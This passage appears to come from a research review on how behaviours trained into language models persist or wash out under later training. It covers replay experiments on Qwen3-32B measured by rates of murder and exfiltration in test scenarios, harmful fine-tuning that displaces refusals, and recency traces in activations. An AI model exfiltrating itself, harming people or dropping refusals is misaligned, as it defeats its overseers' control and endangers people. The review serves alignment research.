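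Each curve comes from a single seed, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the result as strong evidence of the effect's direction but not a precise estimate of its size. Midtraining also gave the second version more material on the philosophy, so its greater durability could come from the extra data as well as the timing. The result still agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding of slower forgetting after early exposure.

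The philosophy training had lowered the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the same later training raised them. To try to preserve both the philosophy and the scores, de la Fuente and Conmy used replay, which mixes earlier or general data into a later stage. They combined 9,963 examples of the philosophy with 2,956 generic answers by Qwen. The table compares their own versions of the model.

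| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Average rate of murder and exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 70% | About 40% to 46% |
| Philosophy examples only | 48.0% | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Replay added afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Replay preserved both the behavior and the science score when it was included from the start. When added afterwards, it restored the science score but removed nearly all of the behavior. The last row comes from a separate older run, and the paper gives its murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another. Both figures are far above the 5.4% for mixed replay, an average over three seeds.

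The recovery of the science score suggests that the philosophy training had covered the models' knowledge rather than erased it. Generic questions are unlikely to teach a model much advanced science, so most of that knowledge must have survived. Part of the earlier drop came from models failing to give any final answer. In a related run that updated all the parameters, the philosophy training cut the share of questions with a usable answer from about 98% to 71%. The models also did worse on the questions they finished.

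It is harder to tell whether the philosophy was erased or only covered, since the experiment did not test how quickly it would return. The later data were harmless but not entirely neutral. The original Qwen had written them before it learned the philosophy, so training on them taught the model to answer as it had before. This may also be why early replay works better, since a model trained throughout on its old way of answering generic questions has little to change when it is trained on such questions again.

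de la Fuente and Conmy report that the behavior also survived later training better after mixed replay than after SFT alone, but they call their controlled comparisons suggestive. Wash-out was stronger when they continued training the same LoRA matrices that carried the behavior than when they trained a new set or all the parameters. How much a model loses therefore depends partly on which parameters the later training changes.

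### Equal answers, different probabilities

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, models with different pretraining schedules gave equally well-aligned free-form answers but different next-token probabilities. The models were small transformers trained on invented profiles of people. Five rules determined which profiles counted as aligned. One required anyone with a certain name to be a builder.

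In the balanced schedule, the share of pretraining profiles that broke a rule stayed at 40%. In the imbalanced schedule, the share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total number of violations was the same. Every model then trained only on profiles that followed the rules. The researchers repeated each schedule with 20 random seeds.

Almost none of the 500 profiles in the free answers broke a rule. The models differed when the researchers gave them 250 unfinished profiles, each of which triggered one rule and stopped just before the word that rule determined. Models from the balanced schedule did clearly worse on these.

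A third schedule reversed the imbalanced one, so that the share of violations in the pretraining data fell from 80% to 5%. These models broke the rules less than those from the original imbalanced schedule just before fine-tuning, but more afterward, when they did as badly as models that had seen 80% violations throughout. Neither the cleaner later pretraining nor the aligned fine-tuning had undone the effect of the early exposure, which is hard to explain if the latest training overwrites the rest.

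Memorization, rather than a hidden preference for breaking rules, might explain the difference between the two tests. The models trained on only 1,200 profiles for hundreds of epochs, so some may have failed to generalize the rules. Their free writing may have partly repeated memorized profiles, while the unfinished profiles were new to them. The effect persisted with larger datasets and more rules, which makes memorization less likely to be the whole explanation.

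The paper's other experiment suggests that "covered" can be misleading, because later training can reuse parts of the machinery behind the old behavior instead of adding a separate layer over it. Small transformers learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, and then to refuse one of the two tasks. Refusal mostly ran through the components that had performed the copying.

Refusals in language models may work similarly. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), earlier research suggests that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them internally as harmful. This is consistent with the classifier that kept working after Gemma-2-9B was trained on Alpaca. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning displaced and destabilized the internal structures that produce refusals in a Llama model.

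Both findings can be true if the model still recognizes harm but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. Its knowledge of harm would then be only covered, while its refusal behavior would be partly erased.

### Traces of when a model learned something

A model can even retain signs of the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with an invented alias so that the model could not use what it knew from pretraining.

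They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read a new kind of question about each alias. A linear classifier could tell people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people the classifier had not been trained on. The average activity for the six sets lay along one direction, in the order the model had been trained on them.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an older set, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the ordering. Longer training on a set also moved it that way, so the signal reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on a set. They then trained the model for 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together, and the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

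The mixed training neither rewarded nor penalized the model for keeping the sets apart. This could be a general reason why traces of earlier stages last.

The six sets were about different people and never contradicted each other, so the experiment does not show how models resolve conflicts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model to report which of two stages an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on new aliases. A model can therefore learn to use the signal, but the researchers don't claim that models ordinarily do.

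A model that used the signal could still favor the older training. The bicycle model might represent its sales training as more recent than its honesty training and still follow either one. To test whether the signal affects which training prevails, researchers could teach a model one fact about a person and later a contradictory one, then shift its internal activity along the recency direction. If the model's answer changed from one fact to the other, the signal would be helping to determine which stage prevails.
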